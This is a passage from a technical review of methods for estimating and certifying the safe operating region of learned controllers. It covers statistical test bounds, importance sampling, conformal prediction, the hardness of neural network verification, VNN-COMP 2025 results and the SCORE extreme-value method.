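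The choice of training conditions explains much of the gain. In Dubins, the car can survive some rare combinations of speeds only by overtaking through a tight gap. The new method trained on these combinations far more often than VDS, one of the curriculum methods. Its policy learned to overtake, while the policy trained with VDS crashed. In Hopper, a robot that starts over the gap needs a special recovery move. Once the policy had learned to stay safe elsewhere, about a third of the training runs started in that small area, and the robot eventually learned the move.

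Ablations, which removed one part at a time, support this explanation. Removing the explore distribution sharply reduced coverage. Removing the rehearsal buffer had less effect on the gain on hard conditions, but it made training unstable and the policy lost more of the easy conditions. Coverage also fell when the researchers replaced the classifier with a model of how dense the recorded successes were in each area. Giving domain randomisation a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only slightly.

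The largest parameter space had nine dimensions and came from a task in which a lunar lander had to reach a platform using camera images. The parameters set the lander's starting position and angle, the platform's position and width, and the positions of two obstacles. The method had a higher safety rate than domain randomisation and the two curriculum methods, which were the only others tested on this task.

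### When "impossible" means that nobody solved it

The reference region in these experiments is the set of conditions that at least one tested method solved in at least one run. Suppose that of 100 conditions, domain randomisation solves 70, the new method solves those and 20 more, and no method solves the last 10. The new method's reported safety rate is then 100%. If another method later solved the last 10, that rate would drop to 90% even though the policy hadn't changed. The rates compare methods fairly, but they don't measure how close any policy comes to F*.

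The classifier has the same limitation. Even an ideal classifier labels a possible condition impossible if no policy has yet solved it. So and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier never labels an impossible condition possible, but this may not hold in practice, because a trained network generalises between examples and can mark an impossible condition near a solved one as possible. The researchers also acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning doesn't meet the assumptions behind their proof that policy training converges.

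A recorded success can be misleading too. Runs ended after 199 steps in ToyLevels and 1,000 in the other main tasks, so any later violation would go unnoticed. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics. If random gusts made a policy fail half its runs from some condition, ten attempts would have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one safe run, which would permanently add the condition to the record.

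To prove that a failed condition was impossible, engineers can analyse a simplified plant that is easier to control than the real one. For example, they could assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. If no controller can avoid a crash in the simplified model, none can with slower brakes. A grid solver may handle the simplified model even if the full one has too many variables. If no controller has succeeded and no such proof exists, the condition remains undecided.

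### Other feasible-set estimates from 2026

A low success rate can be close to the best possible. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables to fly through a gate. The method learns the value backward in time, as DeepReach does, but doesn't need the value's slopes. It chooses each command by comparing the values of the states that the highest and lowest settings would lead to.

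The policy succeeded from only 4.8% of random starts. Feng and colleagues explain that gravity makes most of the other starts break a limit on vertical speed whatever the controller does. Two conventional planners succeeded from 0.3% and 2.1%, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The learned value also labelled about a fifth of the policy's successful starts unsafe, so an engineer who trusted it would have ruled out conditions that the policy could handle.

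*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also errs towards caution. It estimates safe sets for a quadrotor with 10 state variables flying among spheres. Collisions occurred in at most 0.16% of its test runs, compared with up to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. The paper's method recovered more than 96% of a reference safe set in a room with sparse obstacles and in a larger room, but only 79% among dense obstacles.

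Zhang and colleagues use their critic to correct a policy's actions before the robot carries them out. If no action seems safe, the correction aims for the least harm. They first tested it on a simple system with a known exact answer. A point with limited acceleration had to stay within 1 unit of the origin, which was impossible from about one in twelve random starts. The corrected policy stayed safe from every start where safety was possible, and from the others its average worst violation matched the optimal controller's.

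They then applied it to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay clear of people after a push. Nobody knows the true feasible set for this robot. Some starts led to a violation under every method, and the researchers analysed them separately without calling them impossible. On these starts, the new method intruded least, on average, into the protected area. Its overall safety rate was 85.5%, compared with 84.5% for the best alternative. With 4,096 runs per method, that difference could be due to chance.

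In offline learning, the policy trains on a fixed set of recorded runs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safety value using only actions similar to those in the data, because a critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions are unreliable. A state can therefore look impossible only because the data don't include the action that would have kept the system safe. Data with few failures also give the critic little information about where the boundary of the feasible region lies. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this problem.

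Keswani and colleagues' policies met the safety limit on all 26 benchmark tasks they report, but the limit applies to the average cost per episode. In one driving task, the policy passed with an average cost of about 7.2 against a limit of 10. The benchmark did not test whether the policies stayed safe when they started from states that the critic had labelled feasible.

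## How much does a given number of tests show?

A controller that fails with probability p in a randomly drawn condition passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing all 100 is weak evidence that p is below 1%.

To rule out a failure probability of ε or more, a tester needs enough tests that such a controller would rarely pass them all:

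(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance of being misled, and 1 − δ is the confidence. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, n must be at least ln 0.01/ln 0.999 = 4,602.9, so 4,603 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. The number of tests needed is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many tests, while going from 99% to 99.99% confidence only doubles them.

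The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that nobody changes the controller in response to them. It bounds failures only in the simulator, and these may differ from failures on the road.

### When some tests fail

If m of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of ε that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of m or fewer failures. With m = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ.

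| Failures in 4,603 tests | Observed failure rate | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Tests needed for a 0.1% bound with this many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 4,603 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.14% | about 6,640 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.18% | about 8,400 |
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | about 13,100 |
| 10 | 0.22% | 0.44% | about 20,100 |

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval adds a lower limit by splitting δ between the two ends. For five failures in 4,603 tests, the 99% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.02% to 0.31%. The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because adding tests until the bound looks good enough gives several chances to reach that bound by luck.

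### What the bound leaves open

These formulas don't depend on the number of varying conditions, because each test contributes only a pass or a fail. A tester needs 4,603 tests with no failures whether the controller faces two varying conditions or two hundred.

For the same reason, the bound limits the share of the test distribution that fails but does not locate the failures. Suppose six conditions vary and the tester draws each one evenly from its range. Failures with a total probability of 0.1% could fill a single box that spans 32% of every range, or lie in thousands of tiny pockets. An operator could avoid the box if its location were known.

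A random test also tries only one sequence of disturbances. The controller can pass it from a start outside the feasible region, which contains only starts from which the controller withstands every allowed sequence. In the taxiing study from the third section, a search found failures that random noise of the same size never caused.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If p(θ) is the density of condition θ in operation and q(θ) is its density in the tests, each failure counts with the weight w(θ) = p(θ)/q(θ). The estimated failure probability is

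(1/N) Σ w(θᵢ)ℓ(θᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. On average this equals the true failure probability, provided that the tester knows both densities and q is positive wherever a failure can occur in operation. Moss and colleagues weighted their runway tests in this way.

The method can go badly wrong if the tests rarely reach some of the failures (*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, 2025). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues therefore draw a fraction α of the tests from a suspected failing area and the rest from ordinary operation (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026). No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α).

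Suppose the probability of failure is 0.001%, and all failures lie in a box that contains 0.1% of operating conditions. With α = 0.5, about 50 of 10,000 tests fail, and each counts as 0.002 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.001%. Ordinary sampling would find 0.1 failures on average in the same number of tests.

A guarantee is harder to get than a good estimate. With confidence 1 − δ, Dietrich and colleagues bound the failure probability by

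Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. In the box example, the last term alone is 0.25% at 99% confidence, while 10,000 clean ordinary tests would give a bound of 0.046%. The tester believes that all the failures are in the box, but only the 5,000 tests from ordinary operation check that belief. Importance sampling is therefore better for estimating a very small failure probability than for certifying one with few tests.

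Importance sampling did better in a cruise-control study, where failures were more common. Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starts that would be safe with braking of 8 m/s² and simulated a car that brakes at 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starts failed, mostly near the edge of the set. The error of the importance-sampling bound shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for the binomial bound. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million tests gave an importance-sampling bound of 1.38% and a binomial bound of 1.43%, against a true value of about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because some failures lay outside the suspected failing area.

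### The scenario approach

The scenario approach uses random tests to choose a design and bounds how often that design will fail in new conditions. The designer picks the best values of d variables that satisfy the requirement in all N tests. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

The tests have to be independent, and the problem has to be convex in the chosen variables. It does not have to be convex in the operating conditions, so the approach also works for controllers with non-convex feasible regions.

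Suppose a tester wants a limit on how far a taxiing aircraft strays from the centreline. The smallest limit that holds in every test is the largest deviation recorded, say 1.3 m. This problem has one variable, so for ε = 0.1% and δ = 1% the formula requires 11,211 runs. After that many runs, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of future runs will exceed 1.3 m. The formula overestimates the number of runs needed here, as the exact calculation for one variable again gives 4,603.

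### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each run a score, such as its deviation from the centreline, and uses n calibration runs to predict a limit for the next one. The limit q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next score then satisfies

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε.

The runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

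For ε = 0.1%, 999 calibration runs are enough, and q is the largest of their scores. This guarantee is weaker than the one from 4,603 tests because it averages over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. With 999 runs, there is a 37% chance of drawing a set for which more than 0.1% of future runs exceed q. To be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of future runs exceed q, the tester still needs 4,603 runs.

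*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proves that the two methods in its title are equivalent for learned safe sets. If m of N states sampled from the set fail, conformal prediction gives a Beta(N − m, m + 1) distribution for the safe share of the set. The lower tail of this distribution yields the same binomial formula as a scenario approach that tolerates m failures. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) connects the two theories more generally. Choosing between the methods therefore matters less than deciding whether the guarantee should hold on average or for the particular samples tested.

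### Correcting a learned safe set by shifting its threshold

DeepReach, described in the previous section, learns a safety value for each state, but training errors can give some unsafe states a safe value. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned set by testing its policy. In their notation, safe states have positive values, so an ideal network would have a threshold of zero. Their procedure is to

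1. draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold, and simulate the policy from each;
2. raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the states that failed, then draw a new batch;
3. stop when a whole batch passes.

The threshold does not change after the last batch, so that batch is a fresh test of the final set. But each round gives an unsafe set another chance to pass by luck. With at most M rounds, the chance of accepting a set that fails too often is at most Mδ. Lin and Bansal chose δ = 10⁻¹⁶, so the added risk hardly matters. With ε = 0.1%, their formula required 75,683 states per batch.

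In a problem with nine state variables, where three cars had to avoid one another, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Of a further million simulations started from the remaining states, 0.0005% failed, which is below the 0.1% bound. For a single car with a well-trained network, the final threshold was −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged the set.

A single threshold also shrinks the set in places where the network is accurate. Lin and Bansal used a deliberately undertrained network whose errors were concentrated around one heading. They sorted states into ten groups by predicted danger and gave each group its own threshold, which increased the certified volume by 35%. *ConDR* (2026) objects to such corrections because the worst error determines how far the set shrinks.

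The 2023 method addresses this by accepting some failures and computing the bound from the binomial formula. On the three-car problem, the certified volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the bound on the unsafe share rose from 0.001% to 0.026%. Lin and Bansal call this a small decrease in safety, but the new bound allows about 26 times as many failures. They also retrained a value network on simulated outcomes before certifying it. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, this raised the certified volume at a 0.01% bound from zero to 0.19.

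*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) extends a certified region while a simulated drone is racing. When the drone is outside the region, the program places a ball of states around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates 158 random starts. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and tests a new batch. This takes 47 milliseconds on average, but 158 tests show only that the failure probability is at most 10%, with 99.9% confidence. That bound is acceptable for a simulated race but would be too loose for a car carrying passengers.

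### When operating conditions differ from test conditions

The weights from importance sampling also show how far a bound can deteriorate when conditions change. Let p now be the density of conditions in the tests and r the density in deployment. If r(θ) ≤ k·p(θ) for every condition θ, the probability of failure in deployment is

∫ ℓ(θ)r(θ)dθ ≤ k∫ ℓ(θ)p(θ)dθ ≤ kε.

Suppose 5% of a car's test runs were on ice, and the manufacturer then sells it in a region where every winter road is icy. If the mix of speeds and gaps on ice stays the same, each icy condition is 20 times as likely in that region's winter as in the tests. With k = 20, a bound of 0.1% on the failure probability becomes 2%. The true failure probability is 2% if the controller fails in exactly 0.1% of test conditions and all of those failures are on ice.

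Keeping the bound at 0.1% for any such change would require a test bound of 0.005%, which takes about 92,100 clean tests. If the manufacturer knows the new conditions in advance, it can draw 4,603 tests from those conditions instead. For a condition that never occurs in the tests, no finite k exists, so the tests provide no bound.

Some methods adjust a controller's safety margin during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the predicted safety value with an updated one after each step, then adjusts the point at which a backup policy takes over. This bounds the average rate of actions that the learned value function classes as unsafe. The average can stay low even if many such actions occur close together, and the value function can be wrong.

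### Why a tester cannot reuse tests freely

A failure search uses earlier results to choose each test, so the tests are not independent draws from operating conditions. In the three-neuron loop, a gradient search that starts at 0.8 never reaches a failure. Someone who treated 4,603 of its tests as random would claim a failure probability below 0.1%, although 3.8% of starts fail. Moss and colleagues chose their runway tests partly to find failures, so treating those tests as random would greatly overstate the failure probability.

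In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) obtain a bound even though they choose which states to test. They draw a large pool of random states. Their program repeatedly simulates the state where its map of the safe set seems most likely to be wrong, then updates the map. It stops when the map no longer seems wrong enough at any remaining state to justify another simulation. If a few chosen states determine the map, the rest of the pool can support a claim about new states. A separate set of random simulations is used to calibrate the estimate of where the map is wrong.

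On two-dimensional slices of a drone race, Deglurkar and colleagues' method needed fewer simulations than most versions of Lin and Bansal's methods. Its error bound was about 10%, compared with 5% for Lin and Bansal's 2022 method and 1% or less for the best version of their 2023 method. The 10% bound covers both safe states marked unsafe and unsafe states marked safe, while the other bounds cover only the second kind of error. Deglurkar and colleagues reuse one calibration set in every round. They argue that the resulting dependence is weak, but their proof does not measure its effect.

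Retraining on the test set invalidates the bound for a similar reason. Suppose a controller fails 5 of 4,603 tests, and engineers retrain it until it passes all of them. The controller now depends on those tests, so (1 − ε)ⁿ is no longer its chance of passing them all. In an extreme case, a network could memorise the right commands for the 4,603 conditions and fail everywhere else. The engineers can use the failures for training, but they need a new random set of tests to certify the result.

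Choosing among finished controllers causes a milder version of the problem. If 100 controllers each have a 1% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 63%. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this, even when the results are not independent, and raises the number of tests required from 4,603 to 9,206. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) notes a related limit for a planner that compares many possible trajectories. Its conformal guarantee covers a new trajectory that is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, but does not automatically cover the one the planner selects.

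### Probabilistic and worst-case claims

The best argument for probabilistic claims is that testers can make them about the system they intend to use. A random test needs only a simulator and a pass-or-fail result, so it works with camera images, large networks and detailed physics. The proofs in the 2026 competition covered far less. A worst-case proof also depends on assumed limits for gusts or sensor noise, and engineers often can't be sure those limits will hold. Aviation also states its standard as a probability, 10⁻⁹.

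Clean tests alone cannot realistically show that a controller meets that standard, because 99% confidence would require 4.6 billion of them. Extreme-value methods, discussed in the next section, are intended to estimate such low failure rates by extrapolating from near misses.

The best argument for worst-case claims is that conditions in deployment are often not random draws. If a car fails at one unusual motorway exit, a driver who commutes by that exit faces the failure every day, however rare the exit is in the test distribution. An attacker can seek out the failing condition. The controller's own actions can also lead the system into states that the tests rarely sampled. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to the states they sample for verification, not to those the drone encounters in flight.

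Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) make this argument mathematically in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, for sets of states that a system can reach. An estimate of such a set can omit a region that has very little probability but lies far from everything the estimate includes. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of random samples needed to locate the whole set to a given accuracy grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the length of the run.

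Engineers can reasonably rely on a probabilistic bound when they have measured how often each condition occurs and can tolerate occasional failures. If an opponent can choose the conditions, or a single failure would be catastrophic, they need a proof that covers every condition they intend to allow.

Proofs can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a proof rules out failures in 90% of the test distribution. The tester then needs to sample only from the remaining 10%. If 459 tests there find no failures, the tester can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1% in that part, and therefore below 0.1% over the whole distribution. Random sampling alone would need about ten times as many tests to establish the same bound.

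## What happens to each method as the number of dimensions grows?

The bound from random tests does not depend on how many conditions vary. Most other methods get harder as the problem grows, but how much harder depends on what is growing. Four things can grow separately:

- the plant's state variables, such as the 12 positions, angles and velocities of a quadrotor;
- the operating parameters, such as payload and friction;
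- the observations, which are the numbers the controller reads at each step;
- the size of the network.

A system with few state variables can still have a controller with many inputs. The state of the taxiing aircraft in the third section consists mainly of position and heading, but its network takes 128 pixels as input.

| Method | What limits it most | What matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solver for the largest feasible region | state variables and parameters | observations and network size, because the calculation involves no network |
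| Map fitted to tests | state variables and parameters that vary between tests | observations and network size |
| Search for counterexamples | every number the search can vary, including disturbances | network size |
| Lyapunov proof | state variables, then network size | observations, if the controller reads the state directly |
| Reachability analysis | starting conditions that vary, observations and network size | state variables with a known starting value |
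| Random tests | none of the four | all four |

A larger network or a more detailed plant still makes each simulation slower. Pixels add dimensions to a search if the tester disturbs each one separately, but not if the simulator computes each image from the aircraft's position and the lighting.

### Grids, ellipsoids and pockets

The table below shows what happens when every variable has the same range, so that the condition space is a cube.

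| Dimensions | Grid points at 50 per axis | Time at a million points a second | Share of the cube inside its largest ball | Random tests needed, on average, to hit a pocket half as wide as each range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds | 79% | 4 |
| 6 | 1.6×10¹⁰ | 4.3 hours | 8% | 64 |
| 10 | 9.8×10¹⁶ | 3,100 years | 0.25% | 1,024 |
| 12 | 2.4×10²⁰ | 7.7 million years | 0.03% | 4,096 |
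| 20 | 9.5×10³³ | 3×10²⁰ years | 0.0000025% | about a million |

A faster computer barely helps a grid solver. At 50 points per axis, a thousandfold speedup pays for fewer than two extra dimensions.

Maps fitted to test results also become harder to build as dimensions are added, though they need fewer points. If each test gives information about conditions up to a fifth of the range away, a rough map needs about 25 tests in two dimensions and almost 10 million in ten. It may need fewer if the margin hardly depends on some of the variables.

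The ball matters because the level sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipsoids, and the ball is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a cube. If the true region is a 20-dimensional cube, the best possible ellipsoid covers only 2.5×10⁻⁸ of its volume. The ellipsoid still touches every face of the cube, so any single variable can reach its limit while the others stay at their nominal values. It excludes conditions where many variables are far from nominal at once. If all 20 deviate by the same fraction of their range, the ball allows only 22%, compared with 71% in two dimensions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often several variables deviate together.

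### Why verifying a network is hard in the worst case

The basic verification question is whether any input within given limits makes the network produce a forbidden output. For ReLU networks this question is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

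*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs gaps in earlier proofs of this result. The short proof lists which neurons are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that none exists.

The other half of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron computes a clause:

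or(a, b, c) = 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c).

This equals 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The negation of a is 1 − a, and the sum of the clause values shows whether all the clauses are true. Inputs such as 0.5 could pass this check without being valid truth values, so two more neurons per variable compute relu(ε − a) + relu(a + ε − 1) for some small ε. For a between 0 and 1, this sum reaches ε only at 0 or 1, so the output requirement can use it to exclude the values in between. The network then has a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

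The result rules out a verifier that is fast and conclusive on every network, unless 3-SAT also has a fast solution. It doesn't rule out a fast verifier that sometimes returns UNKNOWN, as enclosure methods do. It also doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, because networks aren't trained to encode logic problems.

The problem is easier when the network has few inputs. In a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of linear pieces grows at most like nʰᵈ. For the single layer of 128 neurons in the second section, the limit rises from 8,257 pieces with two inputs to 5.7 billion with six and 2.6×10¹⁶ with twelve. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming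 that 3-SAT takes exponential time, so the number of inputs has to stay in the exponent of the worst-case running time.

Closed loops add another difficulty because the network acts repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a loop with four state variables in which a ReLU network at most four neurons wide computes the next state. Deciding whether the loop can reach a given set within T steps is NP-complete if each of the T steps adds to the problem's size. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, because such a loop can simulate any computer program. So no procedure can find a safety proof for every safe loop of this kind, although a Lyapunov function or an invariant set may still prove an individual one safe. The construction stores the program's memory in the digits of the state, so a little sensor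 noise would probably destroy it.

### Network sizes in the 2025 verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools did on 25 sets of problems. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest about 138 million. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which came first overall.

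| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs that each question covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks built from 3-SAT puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | every value from 0 to 1 | 100 of 100 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | a ring between two level sets | 80 of 80 |
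| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved all the 3-SAT networks, which use the same construction as the hardness proof. Worst-case hardness therefore did not stop these tools from solving problems with up to 100 variables, but the problems were random and harder ones exist.

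The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network, VGG-16, without difficulty but failed on over a third of the questions about far smaller vision transformers. This is partly because the people who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 questions had removed those that a simple method could verify, while some of the VGG-16 questions involve changing only one pixel.

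A better guide is the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the set of inputs. A neuron that stays on throughout the set is a linear function, and one that stays off can be removed. With 20 switching neurons, answering the question takes at most about a million linear programs, however large the rest of the network is. One problem set tests this directly with networks rewritten to compute the same function using more neurons that can switch. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that set, although it had solved every question in one of the older sets that supplied the originals.

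Controllers are at a disadvantage here because a safety certificate has to hold across the whole state space, whereas a question about one image covers only a tiny neighbourhood in which most neurons may stay fixed. This probably helps explain why the certificates in the competition have thousands of parameters rather than millions.

Verifiers can be wrong. In one problem set, each of the 50 properties has a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proven and CORA 18. Kaulen and colleagues say these errors probably indicate bugs. They also found that rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another.

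Verifiers are still getting faster. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN from looking ahead before choosing how to split a problem. These speedups extend what is practical to verify, but they don't change the worst case.

### SCORE: estimating the worst case from samples

A Lyapunov proof has to show that V̇, the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V, is negative everywhere in a region. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead estimates the largest value of V̇ from samples, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

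SCORE starts with a given V and a level set V ≤ ρ. A separate local proof has to cover a small level set around the target, where V̇ approaches zero, and SCORE works on the rest.

1. **Sample.** Many chains start at random points and climb towards high values of V̇, with some random noise:

   xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η∇V̇(xₖ) + √(2Tη)·nₖ).

Here η is the step size, T sets the amount of noise, nₖ is a random vector, and Π moves any point that has left the region back into it. This is called Langevin sampling, and its noise helps chains escape from minor peaks. The program then divides the chains into blocks, keeps only the highest final V̇ in each block, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these block maxima. The fit gives a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper end at z* = μ − σ/ξ, which estimates the largest possible V̇. If ξ is zero or positive,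 SCORE rejects the level set. Next, the program bootstraps the estimate: it repeatedly resamples the block maxima with replacement and refits the distribution. A high percentile of the resulting endpoints serves as an upper confidence bound. SCORE accepts the level set if this bound is below zero and the maxima pass a goodness-of-fit test.

A binary search over ρ then looks for the largest level set that passes. Rejecting a level set is often quick, because a single point where V̇ is positive is a counterexample.

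The theory predicts the shape parameter ξ from the form of the peak in V̇. Near an ordinary rounded peak, V̇ falls with the square of the distance, so the points where V̇ is within z of its maximum fill a ball of radius proportional to √z. In N dimensions, the ball's volume is proportional to z^(N/2), which gives ξ = −2/N. For other isolated peaks, ξ = −p/N, where p describes how V̇ falls away from the maximum. The theory does not cover plateaus or peaks that are flat in some direction.

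This formula also shows why even a statistical method has difficulty in many dimensions. Suppose the fit gives μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.01. With four state variables, ξ is −0.5 and the endpoint is −0.03, so the level set may pass. With 20 variables, ξ is −0.1 and the endpoint is +0.05, so it fails. With 500 variables, the endpoint is 250σ above μ, and a small error in the fitted shape moves the endpoint a long way. In many dimensions, a level set can pass only if the block maxima lie very close together compared with their distance from zero.

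### How far SCORE's results reach

Zanotta and colleagues gave each method ten minutes per system and recorded the largest number of state variables for which it accepted a region.

| Method | Largest system accepted |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation, checked by an SMT solver | 2 |
| Input-convex network, checked by an SMT solver | 2 |
| Neural Lyapunov function, checked by an SMT solver | 10 |
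| Sum-of-squares programming | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

The 500-variable result, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, is much less impressive than it looks because the systems tested are linear, ẋ = Mx, and the researchers built M to be stable. A linear system settles from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of M have negative real parts, and a laptop can compute 500 eigenvalues in about a second. Solving the linear equation MᵀP + PM = −I also gives an exact Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, for which V̇ = −‖x‖². The test shows that the sampling and fitting run at this size, but not that they find the worst point of a complicated nonlinear loop. The comparison also leaves out the branch-and-bound verifiers that did best in the Lyapunov section.

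The Van der Pol oscillator is a nonlinear test with two state variables. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE certified 83% with the same V, so replacing the proof with a statistical bound reduced the certified share by 12 percentage points. With a V from the researchers' own simpler method, SCORE certified only 37%. Finding a good V was therefore a bigger problem than checking it, and Zanotta and colleagues say finding one in high dimensions remains an open problem. Neither experiment includes a neural controller.

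The guarantee also requires the chains to mix, meaning they run long enough for their samples to follow the distribution the theory assumes. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run can't generally establish this, and that passing the goodness-of-fit test doesn't prove it. If the actual and assumed distributions differ by up to 5 percentage points in the probability of any event, a nominal 99.99% confidence can fall to as little as 94.99%. Nobody knows the true difference for a new system. This is especially worrying for a neural policy with a narrow failing pocket, because all the chains could miss the pocket and still produce well-behaved maxima. SCORE is most useful for rejecting a bad V quickly, and its acceptances deserve less trust than the confidence level implies.

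### What can be given up to go further

**Worst-case soundness.** SCORE gives up worst-case soundness, and so does one of the methods in NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition. That method uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proven, probably by using conformal prediction, while α,β-CROWN reported 100. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 19 of NNV's 190 answers were wrong. A one-in-ten error rate may be acceptable when choosing which controller to develop further, but not when declaring one safe.

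**Full coverage.** A proof can handle a large network if it covers only a small set of conditions. In another part of the competition, the tool PyRAT settled all 100 questions about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects from a moving camera. But each question covered only movements of around 0.01 mm or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. At that scale, covering one metre of movement along a line would take 50,000 proofs, and covering every heading as well would take 36 billion. Such proofs are therefore practical for checking a few critical conditions but not for mapping the feasible region.

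Engineers who are free to choose the policy can restrict the network to a form that is easier to analyse, or train it on sets as in the reachability section. Froese and colleagues give the example of the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a network's output can change. Computing it is NP-hard for general ReLU networks, but one version takes polynomial time for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Requiring convexity rules out many useful policies, though, such as a steering command that rises with the error and then levels off at its upper limit.

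**Joint treatment of all the variables.** Splitting 12 state variables into four groups of three reduces a grid from 2.4×10²⁰ points to 500,000. Each group then has to treat the others as disturbances, which can hide the way they work together. Take the loop

x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.4y,  y⁺ = −0.4x + 0.8y.

Each step rotates the state and shrinks its distance from zero by 11%, so the loop settles from every starting state. An analyst who treats y as an unknown between −1 and 1 can only conclude that x might grow to 1.2, and the bound keeps growing after that. Decomposition works better when the groups affect each other weakly. Zanotta and colleagues cite work that uses decomposition to build Lyapunov functions for linked subsystems, but their own 500-variable system links every variable to every other, so it has no natural groups. Leaving out an interaction is worse than treating it as a disturbance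 because the result can be unsafe, as it was in the pairwise analysis of three vehicles in the section on impossible conditions.

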